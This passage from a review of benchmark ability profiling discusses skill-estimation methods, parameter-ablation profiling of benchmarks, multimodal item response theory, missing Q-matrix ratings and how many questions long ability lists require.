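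Their predictions of success on unseen questions have a similar weakness. They scored between 0.77 and 0.81 when the abilities came from one maths benchmark and the questions from another. A method based on each model's overall accuracy scored 0.50, but it can't do better than that because it gives a model the same chance of success on every new question. A rating of each question's difficulty would have been a fairer comparison.

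Arda and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether their estimates measure specific skills. GPT-4o mini named the skills that each of 9,523 questions needs, and a program merged similar names into 100 skills. Once the researchers removed what a model's overall accuracy could predict, the model's estimated level of a skill correlated at 0.35 with its accuracy on new questions for that skill. But the correlation was still 0.22 when they shuffled the new questions between skills within each benchmark. When they used the models' scores on 38 ordinary subtasks in place of overall accuracy, the correlation was 0.02. For these benchmarks, a developer would learn almost as much from a list of subtask scores as from the skill profiles.

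The profiles also failed to carry over to very different questions. When the researchers trained the program on three benchmarks and tested it on two others, its predictions scored 0.47, no better than guessing. One of the new benchmarks tests whether models follow detailed instructions, which takes some skills that no question in the first three covered. The good results in *Beyond Scores* came from training on one set of maths questions and testing on another, a much smaller difference.

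### Disabling parts of a model

People who rate a question have to imagine how a model answers it. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model instead. They chose ten abilities, partly from CHC theory, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who saw a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92% of the time.

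For each ability, the researchers found the parameters that mattered most for its questions and set about 1% of the parameters in certain layers to zero. They then ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks and calculated

impact = (normal score − damaged score) / (normal score − chance score)

An impact near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on the disabled parameters, and an impact near 0 means it hardly depends on them. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on the parameters for temporal and commonsense reasoning than on those for deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures.

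The method has the advantage of working on a single model, and it gives evidence about causes, whereas the other methods rely on correlations. However, one result casts doubt on whether the disabled parameters match the abilities they are named after. Disabling the "quantitative reasoning" parameters in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. Disabling the same parameters lowered its score on a benchmark of factual questions from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Since the impact was larger on factual questions, these parameters probably do a lot besides arithmetic.

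The researchers repeated the work on two other small models and found an average similarity of 0.64 between profiles, on an index where 1 means identical. They take this as broad agreement, but two lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 would typically score about 0.85 on the index as the paper defines it, so 0.64 is not evidence that the models agree.

### What images would add

Apart from MM-Vet, all the methods so far have been tested only on text. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, applied a related method to 24 multimodal models on MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench. They presented questions in four forms: complete, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither. In their formula, a model's ability on a question is a sum of up to four parts:

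ability = general + image + text + combining the two

The image part counts only if the model gets the image, the text part only if it gets the text, and the last part only if it gets both. The questions have matching parts, so the program can find those that require a model to combine the two inputs. In one test, the researchers replaced half the questions with deliberately spoiled ones. The program chose a tenth of the questions, and ranking the models on those gave nearly the same order as the original ranking.

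| Method | What it separates | Source of the ratings | Images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 6 capabilities | The designers | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Levels of ability, knowledge and other demands | GPT-4o | No |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | 35 maths abilities | A language model, with expert checks | No |
| Arda and colleagues | 100 skills | GPT-4o mini | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 abilities | Damage to the model | No |
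| Uebayashi and colleagues | Use of the image, the text and both | Answers with parts of the question missing | Yes |

Separating the text from the image provides a check that ability ratings need, though it doesn't separate the abilities themselves, since the image part covers everything from reading a chart to judging depth. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models that saw only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D and 51.2% of those in MMMU. A rater looking at AI2D questions would naturally rate them high for reading diagrams, which would be wrong for the many questions that models can answer without the diagram.

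Pictures also make it easier to change one demand at a time. In the chart example, a designer could ask for the values alone, then give the values as text and ask for the sum, and then ask the original question. If a model scored 90%, 60% and 54%, the results would fit the all-needed rule. A score between 54% and 60% on the original question could mean that the model tended to fail both steps on the same charts. A score of 70% would be higher than its score on the sums alone, which would suggest that it could answer some questions without doing the arithmetic. This method takes three versions of each question, but it lets the designer test the combination rule instead of assuming it.

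### What the ratings cost

A missing rating can reverse a diagnosis. The model that reads charts correctly 60% of the time and does arithmetic correctly 90% of the time scores 54% on questions that need both. If the designer forgets to record the need for chart reading, that score suggests poor arithmetic, even though arithmetic is the model's strength. Experts are prone to such omissions. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) describes an "expert blind spot", in which people who know a subject well overlook the basic skills that a question requires.

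The usual checks may not find the omission. When three people reviewed 780 of the ratings in *SkillEval*, at least two of them accepted 83.6% of the ratings. But they judged only whether a question needed the skills already listed for it, not whether any were missing. Agreement between raters matters here as much as in sorting tasks, but it can't reveal a skill that all the raters overlook.

It may also be unclear which skills a question requires, because there can be several ways to solve it. GPT-4o mini named noticeably different skills when it was given a worked solution along with the question. The overlap in wording between the two sets of skills was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 between two runs without the solution. A second language model showed no overall preference for either set.

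Liu, Xu and Gu use the models' answers to correct the ratings, which can reveal a skill that nobody had thought of. But, as with GOLD's pruning loop, a designer who does this should test the result on other models and questions.

No program can separate abilities that always occur together in the questions. In MM-Vet, maths never appears without text reading, so a model that can't add and a model that can't read digits may get the same maths score. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few sums given as text instead of in an image would. A designer can check for this problem before collecting any scores by comparing the columns of the Q-matrix. If one ability's column has a 1 only where another's does too, the benchmark needs questions that test the first ability without the second.

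Finally, longer lists of abilities need many more questions. If each ability is either present or absent, six abilities allow 2⁶ = 64 profiles, and the 28 that Liu, Xu and Gu used allow about 268 million. Of the 35 maths abilities in *Beyond Scores*, 16 had too few questions in at least one benchmark to be compared across all three, even though the minimum was only about ten. With ten questions, chance typically moves a score near 60% by about 15 points; with a hundred, it moves the score by about 5. Longer lists also make rating more laborious. Rating 9,523 questions on 100 skills takes 952,300 decisions, so researchers use language models to do it.

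These ratings can reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. In *SkillEval*, a program chose each question based on the model's earlier answers, and 20 questions chosen this way estimated the model's benchmark scores as accurately as 100 random ones.

Researchers can't rely on the scores to choose the list of abilities either, because when Arda and colleagues tried lists of between 50 and 500 skills, the accuracy of their predictions hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues instead based their list on CHC theory and on research into animal minds and AI, while Zhang, Gong and colleagues adapted Bloom's taxonomy and school curricula. A theory also has to define each ability, because a rater who gives a question 3 out of 5 for "reasoning" needs to know whether recalling what a broom is for should count.
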